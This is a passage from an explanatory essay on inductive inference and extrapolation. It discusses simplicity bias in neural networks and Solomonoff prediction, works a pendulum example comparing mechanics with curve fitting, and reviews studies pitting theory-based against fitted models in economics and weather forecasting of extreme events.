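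Some dependence on the reference computer remains, though Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on one that keeps the constants small. Two learners with different information will also make different predictions. The theorem limits how much either can lose to a rival, but it does not determine which is right about the next emerald.

### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

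Several experiments suggest that neural networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions, even though nobody programs them to be. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), researchers gave random weights to a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded which function it computed. The functions that came up most often were all simple.

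This did not show that networks predict well because they prefer simple functions, since the researchers could not weaken that preference. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it by drawing the network's weights from a wider range, which makes the type of network they used behave more chaotically. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and an S-shaped activation function, and they drew its weights at random 100 million times. It took seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured each function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortened its list of 128 outputs.

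With a narrow range of weights (a standard deviation of 1), a function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancelled and every level of complexity was about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most draws gave one. If probability fell only slightly more slowly than 2^(−K), as 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level of complexity would together be 1,024 times as likely as those 100 bits simpler.

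Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the rest. As the counting theorem implies, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance. The network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors than the other when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also did worse as the range of starting weights grew.

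This is the best evidence so far that the preference matters, because the researchers changed the preference while holding the data fixed. But a wider range of weights also makes a network more sensitive to small changes in its input. Functions with low sensitivity tend to be simple, so the experiment does not fully separate a preference for short descriptions from a preference for smoothness. The 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* does prove that all functions become equally likely in the fully chaotic limit, so the preference disappears there.

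Goldblum and colleagues looked for the same preference in larger models and on unfamiliar data. They defined a small language of formulas for number sequences to measure each sequence's complexity exactly. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter formulas, and the preference was stronger in its larger versions. Even language models with random weights tended to favour simpler sequences.

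They also rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. A description-length bound accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new rows, even though neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. This counts against the view that such networks work only because photographs are smooth. Still, methods based on decision trees have often done better on tables.

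Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why the match between networks and data should continue. The no-free-lunch theorem for series of problems counts against an argument from past success. Sterkenburg adds that the complexity measure in Mingard's experiment comes from one popular compression method, and that nothing identifies it with the universal measure. Sterkenburg thinks researchers still have to establish which kinds of data this bias suits. Doing so would also help with the explanatory gap that critics see in the appeal to smooth exact fits.

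### An ideal that nobody can compute

Solomonoff's mixture can't be computed, because it depends on the output of every program, including programs that never finish, and no general method can identify those. A cleverer design would not help, because Putnam's argument shows that for any computable predictor, there is a sequence on which it always fails and a computable rival does well. We can approximate the mixture by running more programs for longer. The approximations eventually settle on the mixture's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

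Sterkenburg thinks this undermines the best philosophical argument for the method. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that, since no method can succeed in every possible world, we should look for one that succeeds whenever any method does. The regret bound seems to show that the mixture is such a method when its rivals are limited to computable predictors, which are plausibly the only ones people can use. But the mixture is not computable, so by the same standard people can't use it.

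Ebtekar and colleagues treat the mixture as an ideal for unlimited computing power, and the relative version does not change that. They describe an approximation that competes with every short, fast predictor, but its running time grows exponentially with the predictor's length. For a 100-bit predictor, the slowdown is a factor of about 10³⁰. Even a 30-character command that downloads a good model is 240 bits long, which makes the factor about 10⁷².

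Sterkenburg also doubts that aiming at the ideal is useful advice, because any computable method counts as an approximation to the mixture for some choice of universal machine. The relative version helps somewhat, because the learner's information limits the choice of machine, so nobody can pick one afterwards to justify a favourite method. But the relative version doesn't settle which practical methods come close to the ideal.

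### Low regret and high error

If the verdicts come from tossing a fair coin, every realistic predictor loses about one bit a morning. The mixture therefore has very small regret even though it is wrong half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure their version will predict accurately. They claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better.

The bound also applies only to the total loss, which can hide an important error. Suppose every bowl is tasty for a million mornings and bad from then on. Specifying the day of the change takes about 20 bits, so the mixture may give a change on that day a probability of around one in a million. Its loss that morning is then about 20 bits, which is trivial over a million predictions but could be the only loss that matters to someone who relies on a single prediction under new conditions.

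The guarantee holds for log loss, which penalises a wrong prediction less when it is less confident, but not for the number of wrong answers. A sequence like Putnam's can make the mixture's best guess wrong on each of 1,000 mornings, while at least one of the fixed guesses, "always tasty" or "always bad", is right on 500 or more. Ebtekar and colleagues think such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, because constructing it requires the mixture's predictions, which are uncomputable.

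The relative version can even weaken the conclusions a learner draws from experience. If the mixture has predicted each bowl in a long run of tasty ones, the probability it gives to a bad bowl next approaches zero. But that probability never falls below a fixed minimum, however long the run, if the same record is only part of the background information q and scoring starts with the next bowl. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that starting there makes the mixture compete with predictors scored only on the new bowls, so it has to allow for more of them.

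### When the simple rule is a shortcut

A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a hard problem is suspicious because it probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. The paper uses a deliberately limited network to detect such shortcuts, because anything that network learns easily may be one. Mingard and colleagues warn that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex functions hard to find when the problem needs them.

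Ebtekar and colleagues discuss classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the background. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures, that a rule based on it takes 20 bits to describe, and that a perfect rule based on the bird's shape takes 2,000. The background rule also adds about 0.29 bits of loss per picture, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description only after about 6,900 pictures. With fewer, preferring short descriptions means choosing the background rule, which would be right only half the time if water and land birds appeared equally often against both backgrounds.

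If the ideal predictor makes this mistake too, then by Ebtekar and colleagues' reasoning the mistake comes from the learner's information and not its algorithm. Better prior information can help. If the learner already has a model that recognises shapes, the shape rule might take only 50 bits, and about 105 pictures would be enough. But if the background matched in every training picture, no number of pictures would make up even that 30-bit difference. Someone would have to supply a picture of a duck on land, or the information that a duck out of water is still a duck.

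## One set of pendulum measurements extended by theory and by curve

A pendulum allows a direct comparison between extending a theory and extending a fitted curve, because anyone can check every step. Suppose a weight hangs from a light, rigid rod, and someone releases it from rest at various angles from the vertical. The angle of release is the *amplitude*, and the time for one complete swing there and back is the *period*. Dividing each period by the period of very small swings gives these readings:

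| Amplitude | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period ratio | 1.0019 | 1.0077 | 1.0174 | 1.0313 |

The task is to predict the ratio at 90° and 170°. The exact values are 1.180 and 2.439, and the ratio grows without limit as the amplitude approaches 180°, where the weight balances upside down. The readings are exact values rounded to four decimal places, so we can first test each method on almost perfect data and then add errors.

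### The cubic through four readings

Exactly one polynomial of degree three or less passes through four points. Its value at 90° is a weighted sum of the four readings, and the weight of the 10° reading is

(90 − 20)(90 − 30)(90 − 40) / [(10 − 20)(10 − 30)(10 − 40)] = −35

The other three weights, calculated in the same way, are 120, −140 and 56. With unrounded readings, the prediction is

−35 × 1.0019072 + 120 × 1.0076690 − 140 × 1.0174088 + 56 × 1.0313405 ≈ 1.171

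This is only 0.8% too low. At 170° the weights are −455, 1,456, −1,560 and 560, and the prediction is 1.69, which is 31% too low. At 180° the cubic still gives a finite value, 1.79.

The quality of the fit gives no warning of this. At 25°, between two readings, the cubic is wrong by only about two millionths. A careful user might also compare it with simpler curves through the last two or three readings:

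| Curve | Prediction at 90° | Prediction at 170° |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the last two readings | 1.101 | 1.212 |
| Quadratic through the last three | 1.164 | 1.594 |
| Cubic through all four | 1.171 | 1.691 |
| Exact value | 1.180 | 2.439 |

The predictions seem to be settling down in both columns, but the last change is a fair guide to the remaining error only at 90°, where the change is 0.007 and the error is 0.009. At 170° the last change is about 0.10 and the remaining error is 0.75. Adding an exact reading at 90° would not remove the error at 170°, since the quartic through all five points gives 1.92 there.

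### How errors in the readings grow

Using the rounded readings changes the cubic's prediction at 90° from 1.171 to 1.174. The new value happens to be closer to the truth, but rounding could equally have moved it the other way. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the typical error of a stopwatch measurement at 0.1%, or about 0.001 here. If each reading can be off by that much, the largest possible change in the prediction is

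0.001 × (35 + 120 + 140 + 56) = 0.351

The readings 1.0029, 1.0067, 1.0184 and 1.0303 are each within 0.001 of the true values and rise steadily, but the cubic through them predicts about 0.82 at 90°, which would mean that wide swings take less time than small ones. If each error had the opposite sign, the cubic would predict about 1.52. Errors of up to 0.001 can shift the prediction by 4.03 at 170°, but by only 0.00125 at 25°. *Upper bounds for the error in some interpolation and extrapolation designs* (2011) calls this extreme sensitivity the main defect of any such scheme.

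Repeating the measurements reduces the random error in the prediction, but slowly. Broniatowski and Celant (2014), in *Some overview on unbiased interpolation and extrapolation designs*, show how to divide a fixed number of measurements among the amplitudes, giving more to those with larger weights. With this division, if the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.001, it takes about 1,230 measurements to bring the standard deviation of the prediction at 90° down to 0.01. Measuring at 10°, 17.5°, 32.5° and 40° instead reduces the number to about 980. Their method assumes that the true relation is a polynomial of known degree, which they call an "important and strong assumption". The period ratio is not a polynomial, so no number of measurements would remove the cubic's own error of 0.009.

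A different curve might do better, but only by a limited amount. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, prove a result similar to Trefethen's bounds for equally spaced readings of a function that is analytic and bounded in a known region. They recommend fitting a polynomial of much lower degree than the number of readings would allow. By their rule, a cubic needs at least 37 readings. No method can improve on their worst-case error by more than slowly changing factors.

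For the pendulum, the region can extend almost to 180°. Their formula then implies that to make the worst-case error at 90° ten times smaller, the readings must be about 2,700 times as accurate. For the same improvement at 170°, they must be about 10⁴⁵ times as accurate. Someone who has only the four readings also doesn't know that the region can't extend past 180°.

### The calculation from mechanics

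The theoretical prediction starts from the conservation of energy. As the weight falls, it gains as much energy of motion as it loses in height. For a rod of length L, gravity g and a release angle θ₀, this means that at any angle θ

(dθ/dt)² = (2g/L)(cos θ − cos θ₀)

This equation gives the speed at each point of the swing. Adding up the time spent on each small piece of the path gives the period. The length and gravity cancel when we divide by the small-swing period, and *Period of a nonlinear pendulum* (2023) gives the result in a convenient form:

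ratio = 1 / AGM(1, cos(θ₀/2))

To find the *arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM) of two numbers, we replace them with their average and the square root of their product, and repeat until they converge.

| Amplitude | Start | After one step | After two steps | After three steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1, 0.7071 | 0.8536, 0.8409 | 0.8472, 0.8472 | 0.8472, 0.8472 | 1.180 |
| 170° | 1, 0.0872 | 0.5436, 0.2952 | 0.4194, 0.4006 | 0.4100, 0.4099 | 2.439 |
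| 180° | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.125, 0 | Infinite |

This calculation does not use the four readings, so errors in them cannot affect its predictions. The readings only test whether this pendulum behaves as the theory assumes, and they agree equally well with the theory and the cubic. Evidence for mechanics from other experiments favours the theory at 170°, as does the fact that the same equation applies at every angle.

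The period ratio also diverges very gradually as the amplitude approaches 180°, which is why the readings show so little sign of it. *The Not-so-simple Pendulum* (Lynch, 2014) gives an approximation for amplitudes near 180°, which implies that the ratio rises by only about 1.5 each time the remaining angle to 180° shrinks tenfold. A 10-centimetre pendulum released a ten-billionth of a radian from the top would still reach the bottom in about 2.5 seconds, and its period ratio would be about 16.

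### A theory that is wrong

According to the best-known pendulum law, the period does not depend on the amplitude. The law therefore predicts a ratio of 1 at every amplitude, which Lima and Arun note is 15.3% too low at 90°. At 170° it is 59% too low, and the law is less accurate than the cubic at both angles.

According to a well-known story, Galileo found this law by timing a swinging chandelier in Pisa against his pulse. Lynch remarks that more precise timing would have shown him that wider swings take longer. The law also follows from mechanics if we replace sin θ, which determines the force on the weight, with θ itself. Someone who derives it this way can see where it should fail, which Galileo could not see from his timings, because θ exceeds sin θ by 9% at 40° and by 57% at 90°, and is 17 times as large at 170°.

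Approximations to the full theory can also come with limits on their own error. Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*, writes the ratio as an endless sum:

1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + 25x⁶/256 + …, where x = sin(θ₀/2)

All the terms are positive, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. The coefficients keep shrinking, so treating all the later ones as equal to the last one calculated gives a value that is too high. With the terms shown, the ratio must lie between 1.172 and 1.185 at 90°, and between 1.48 and 13.95 at 170°. The width of the second range shows that four terms are not enough at that angle. The user can't calculate such limits for the cubic without assuming something about the true curve.

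### A string instead of a rod

Now suppose the weight hangs from a string. Below 90° an ideal string behaves exactly like a light rod, so the four readings are the same and the cubic still predicts 1.69 at 170°. But a string can only pull. *Playing Lato-lato is Difficult and This is Why* (2024), a paper about a toy with two balls on strings, gives the condition for a string to stay taut:

mL(dθ/dt)² + mg cos θ > 0

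At release the speed is zero, and above 90° the cosine is negative, so the condition fails immediately. A weight released at 170° falls straight down for almost two string lengths before the string jerks tight. The formula for the period no longer describes this motion, and the reason follows from the same mechanics used to derive the formula.

The point at which the string goes slack depends on how the motion starts. If someone instead pushes the weight from the bottom, just hard enough that it would reach 170° on a rod, then on a string it would leave its circular path at about 131°. In *loop de loop*, jsd (2006) derives the same limit from the balance between gravity and the weight's circular motion, and notes that a rigid strut removes the limit.

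To extend the measurements correctly, someone using the theory must know whether the pendulum has a rod or a string. They can find out by looking at the pendulum, though not from the readings. Someone using the cubic could look too, but the cubic has no parameter that represents the difference.

### Partial theory as a constraint on a fit

Many people who fit curves know something about the process but not enough to derive a formula. Here, the ratio must be 1 at zero amplitude by definition. Molina, in *Simple Linearizations of the Simple Pendulum for Any Amplitude*, adds that by symmetry the period depends only on the size of the amplitude, so releasing the weight on the left or the right makes no difference. For a smooth relation, this rules out odd powers of θ and suggests the simple rule

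ratio = 1 + bθ²

Fitting b to the 40° reading gives 1 + 0.03134 × (90/40)² = 1.159 at 90°. An error in the reading grows by a factor of (90/40)², or about 5. The next table compares predictions from this rule and others, all made from exact readings. The last column shows how far each prediction at 90° could move if each reading were off by up to 0.001.

| Rule | Readings used | At 90° | At 170° | Possible shift at 90° |
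|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + bθ² | 40° | 1.159 | 1.57 | 0.005 |
| 1 + bθ² + cθ⁴ | 20°, 40° | 1.177 | 1.84 | 0.14 |
| Even powers up to θ⁸ | All four | 1.180 | 2.10 | 138 |
| Ordinary cubic | All four | 1.171 | 1.69 | 0.35 |
| Full mechanics | None | 1.180 | 2.439 | 0 |

Adding even powers brings the prediction closer to the truth when the readings are perfect, but the rule with four even powers is useless with ordinary readings, so symmetry alone doesn't make a fit stable. The simplest rule is stable because it has only one coefficient to estimate, and the partial theory makes that one coefficient a reasonable choice. In the worst case, the cubic predicts better than the simplest rule at 90° only if every reading is accurate to about 0.00004, so rounding to four decimal places is too coarse.

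The readings can reveal that the simple rule is inexact, if they are accurate enough. With θ in radians, fitting b separately to the four readings gives 0.0626, 0.0629, 0.0635 and 0.0643. These values would be equal if the rule were exact, but they rise. For very small swings, mechanics gives b = 1/16 = 0.0625, which Lima and Arun trace to Bernoulli in 1749. An error of 0.001 in the 40° reading changes its estimate of b by 0.002, which is enough to hide the trend.

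The rule also misses the divergence at 180°. Someone might know that a pendulum can balance upside down without knowing the full formula. NIST's *Physical Applications*, a reference page on pendulums and similar systems, describes this position as an unstable equilibrium, at the boundary between swinging and full rotation. We can build this knowledge into the fit with a rule such as

ratio = 1 / cos(θ/2)ᵖ

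This rule is symmetric, equals 1 at zero and becomes infinite at 180°. Fitting p to the 40° reading gives 0.496, and the rule then predicts 1.188 at 90° and 3.36 at 170°. The first prediction is good, but the second is 38% too high, about as far off as 1 + bθ² was in the other direction. The second prediction fails because knowing that the ratio becomes infinite at 180° is not enough to determine how fast it grows.

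Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, studied weaker constraints, such as requiring that an output always rise with an input. Their programs search for formulas that fit the data and reject any that might break the constraints within a stated range. On 19 synthetic and four real problems, the constrained searches found formulas that obeyed the constraints, and the ordinary searches did not. But the constrained formulas were less accurate on both training and test data, perhaps because the constraints make the search harder. Correct prior knowledge can make a fit more plausible without making it more accurate.

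Suppose we require the pendulum's ratio to rise with amplitude, and to rise ever more steeply. If the readings are exact, any such curve must lie above the straight line through the last two readings at all larger amplitudes, so the ratio is at least 1.101 at 90° and 1.212 at 170°. The constraints set no upper limit. They would rule out the prediction of 0.82, but the cubic through the exact readings satisfies both and is still far too low at 170°.

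### Causes missing from both calculations

Mechanics gives the exact ratio only for a pendulum without friction or air resistance. Lima and Arun found that measured periods were systematically too long at amplitudes above 35°, which they attribute to the air. They reduced the effect by hanging a narrow lead cylinder from 1.5 metres of sewing thread, and their results up to 90° came closer to the theory than two earlier sets of measurements. Someone using the theory knows that it leaves out the air, but has to measure or calculate how much that matters. A curve fitted to readings between 10° and 40° has the advantage of already including the air's effect in that range, but it may lose this advantage at wider swings, where the effect can change.

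If a measurement at 90° disagreed with the theory, the cause would be uncertain, as it was with Neptune and Vulcan, but the theory would suggest checking the pivot, the stiffness of the rod and the air. If the cubic's prediction failed, that would suggest only that the curve needs another term.

Some causes affect the period only at swings wider than those measured. In the *interrupted pendulum*, which jsd traces to a work Galileo published in 1638, a peg catches the string partway through the swing. Suppose the string meets the peg at 60° from the vertical. Swings of up to 40° never reach it, so the four readings are the same with or without the peg. In a 90° swing the string would wrap around the peg, and both the cubic and the mechanics of a free pendulum would give the wrong period. A mechanical calculation can include the peg only if someone has noticed it.

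## Tests of theory-based and fitted models in new conditions

The pendulum comparison favoured theory, because mechanics gives the exact answer and the cubic was fitted to only four readings. Most real comparisons are more even, since working theories are approximate and flexible methods often have huge amounts of data. McFadden's BART forecast was a single comparison with a weak alternative, but several recent studies compare theory-based and fitted models on many cases, in ordinary conditions and after conditions change.

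### Choices between lotteries

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), the economists Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues used data from experiments in which people state the *certainty equivalent* of a lottery, the guaranteed amount of money they consider as good as the lottery. The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 published papers, with between 72 and 8,906 answers per group.

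Two of the methods were theories economists commonly use to model such choices. *Expected utility theory* weights the utility of each prize by its probability, and has one adjustable number, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value. *Cumulative prospect theory* has four adjustable numbers, and accounts for people treating gains and losses differently and overrating or underrating probabilities. The fitted models were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which gives the most weight to answers to similar lotteries.

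The researchers trained each method on nine-tenths of a group's answers and tested it on the rest. Both fitted methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% higher.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They divided each error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the target group, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible.

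| Method | 5th percentile of scores | 95th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

The two methods did equally well in the easiest transfers, but the random forest did much worse in the hardest ones. The researchers also use these percentiles as a forecast. If a new group comes from the same source as the 44 groups, its score has at least an 81% chance of falling between the percentiles. This is conformal prediction applied to whole groups instead of single cases.

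Andrews and colleagues found that learning the quirks of a particular group cannot fully explain why the fitted methods did worse. One of the 14 papers reported tests of people in 30 countries, almost all using the same 27 lotteries. When the researchers repeated the analysis on those 30 groups alone, the ranges of transfer error for theories and fitted methods were indistinguishable. Differences between people reduced the accuracy of all the methods about equally, so the theories' advantage seems to depend on changes in the lotteries.

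A simplified example of theirs shows why. Suppose the only training data is one person who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory fits this if the utility of z dollars is z^0.58, since half of 10^0.58 is about 3^0.58. A decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for everything. If a second person values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. But for a lottery that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise, the theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smaller prize.

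In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When one of these groups supplied the training data, which happened in only 7% of the pairings, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's. In all other pairings it averaged about 1.4 times. The forest's largest failures came from training data that a careful user would have recognised as too narrow, but the theory's smaller advantage in the other pairings is harder to attribute to narrow data.

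### Removing the strongest storms

Physics-based weather models use equations for moving air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next from data on past weather, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather over recent decades. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones by training FourCastNet on five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015.

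Lower pressure at a storm's centre means a stronger storm. The researchers removed from the training data every moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly corresponds to Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
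|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere, also a quarter of the data | Barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

The random removal was a control, which shows that having less data did not cause the failure. Sun and colleagues also trained each version five times from different random weights and ran each trained model from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere, giving 255 forecasts per version. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the predicted pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all forecasts from each version trained on strong storms. In every forecast from the version trained without them, the storm weakened at first and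 its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. When forecasts began after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, this version typically predicted a return towards the pressures in its training data.

Tests on held-out examples of typical weather would not have revealed this problem. The version trained without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, the paths of storms, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

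The experiment shows that one fitted model, FourCastNet, could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. It had no physics-based forecast as a baseline, so it does not show that a theory-based model would have done better on the same storms. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because training it takes little compute. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation.

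### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, directly compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). (Zhongwei Zhang is not the author of the random-label experiments.)

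A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land. One heatwave can produce thousands of records because each square of the map counts separately at each time.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time, and the gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models also predicted too few records, and the further a heat record exceeded the old maximum, the more they underestimated it. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if their forecasts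 had a soft cap near the most extreme values in training.

### Cautious forecasts

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. These AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes their forecasts cautious, whereas HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, without that caution.

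Suppose temperatures at some place follow a bell curve around 20°C with a standard deviation of 3°C. A physics-based forecast equals the true temperature plus an independent, bell-shaped random error with a standard deviation of 2°C. Moving that forecast 4/13 of the way (about 31%) back towards 20°C then gives the lowest squared error.

| Forecast | Typical error on all days | Average forecast when the truth is 29°C | Typical error on those days |
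|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 2.0°C | 29.0°C | 2.0°C |
| Cautious | 1.7°C | 26.2°C | 3.1°C |

The cautious forecast is better overall but worse on the hottest days. It contains the same information as the unadjusted forecast, since anyone could undo the adjustment. Its shortfall on hot days grows in proportion to their distance from 20°C, so the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found could appear without any failure to extrapolate.

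Some evidence supports this explanation, since averaging also made physics-based forecasts less accurate on records. ECMWF also runs an *ensemble*, a set of 50 physics-based simulations with small variations. On record-breaking days, the HRES forecast was above the ensemble average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error.

But Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. Choosing cases by their outcome can favour models that predict extremes too often, a problem known as the *forecaster's dilemma*, so they also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. In the temperature example, the cautious forecast would win on cases chosen this way, so caution alone doesn't seem to explain the result. This check used far fewer cases than the main test.

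### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing probabilistic forecasts. They tested two Google AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble.

One of their measures was the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. Another was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares the whole range of forecast temperatures with the actual temperature. The table gives improvements over the uncorrected physics-based ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The last column gives the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for lead times from half a day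 to five days.

| Ensemble | CRPS, all temperatures | Brier score, heat records | Records missed by every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% better | 14% better | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% better | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% better | 24% better | 9–17% |

London broke its high-temperature record on 19 July 2022. Twelve hours earlier, all 50 physics-based forecasts were still too low, while WeatherGen assigned substantial probability to temperatures close to the one recorded.

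The ranking depends partly on which estimate of the actual weather the models are judged against. The main results use the starting states of ECMWF's forecasts, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when judged against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records in three-day forecasts. An earlier AI model trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when judged against ERA5 but did worst of all against ECMWF's starting states. Fitted models evidently learn the peculiarities of their training data as well as the weather.

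Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check. Against these readings, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, while WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles still missed about half of the station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

These results reverse the practical conclusion for heat, at least for 2022 and these systems. Wessel and colleagues say AI models may still have trouble extrapolating, but that any such trouble did not make their heat forecasts worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF has since increased that ensemble's resolution. The study doesn't cover cold or wind, where Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness as for heat. Zhang's team is now repeating its evaluation with probabilistic AI models, according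 to Physics World.

### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

For tropical cyclones, which kind of model does better depends on what is being predicted. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compared three AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones, scoring each ensemble by the probability it gave to the storm's actual position.

In 2021–2023, GenCast, a version of the model behind WeatherGen trained only on ERA5, beat the physics-based ensemble on 68% of the storms that could be scored. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat it on about 90%. But both AI ensembles tested in 2025 predicted peak winds that were too weak in the first part of each 15-day forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

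Sun and colleagues suggest that the AI model predicted the storms' positions well because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare even when the storm is. The model can therefore predict a rare storm's path using patterns learned from ordinary weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports an exception that fits this explanation. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths more accurately than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but less accurately for rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

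The weak winds in the AI forecasts may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would too. The AI forecasts resembled ERA5 in this respect even after further training on ECMWF's starting states. AI models also do not always predict a cyclone's position better than physics-based models. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone paths better than the AI ensembles did.

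### Combining equations with learned parts

The corrected physics-based ensemble in the heat study is a simple *hybrid*, a model that combines theory with fitting. For each place and lead time, Wessel and colleagues fitted six numbers to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Four adjust the ensemble's average, partly by season, and two adjust its spread.

Before the correction, heat records happened 1.48 times as often as the ensemble's probabilities implied, largely because the 50 simulations were too alike. Afterwards they happened 0.72 times as often as implied, so the correction went too far, but it still cut the share of completely missed records to about the level of the AI ensembles. Much of the physics-based ensemble's poor performance on records therefore came from overconfidence, which a little fitting could reduce, rather than from a mistake in the equations of motion.

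Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale air movement and, within its simulation, uses a neural network for processes too small to calculate directly, such as cloud formation. Zhang and colleagues consider hybrids promising because they might combine AI's ability to learn with physics' ability to extrapolate. Sun and colleagues say that nobody should assume a hybrid can forecast unseen extremes until someone has shown it. Their caution seems justified for cyclones. Strong cyclones get their energy from rising air and condensing water vapour, which are among the processes that NeuralGCM learns from data. Even with correct equations for the large-scale winds, the learned part could still be wrong in a storm stronger than any in training.

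NeuralGCM also could not be included in the main heat comparison. Wessel and colleagues note that it has no operational version and does not forecast temperature near the ground, so they evaluated it separately on temperatures higher in the atmosphere. Its grid squares are 1.5 degrees wide (about 170 kilometres at the equator), compared with a quarter of a degree for the ensembles in the main comparison.

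Economists can similarly divide the work between theory and algorithms. For models like McFadden's, Aboutaleb and colleagues propose using theory to determine the measurable part of each option's utility and an algorithm to select the form of the random part.

### How wider training data changes the test

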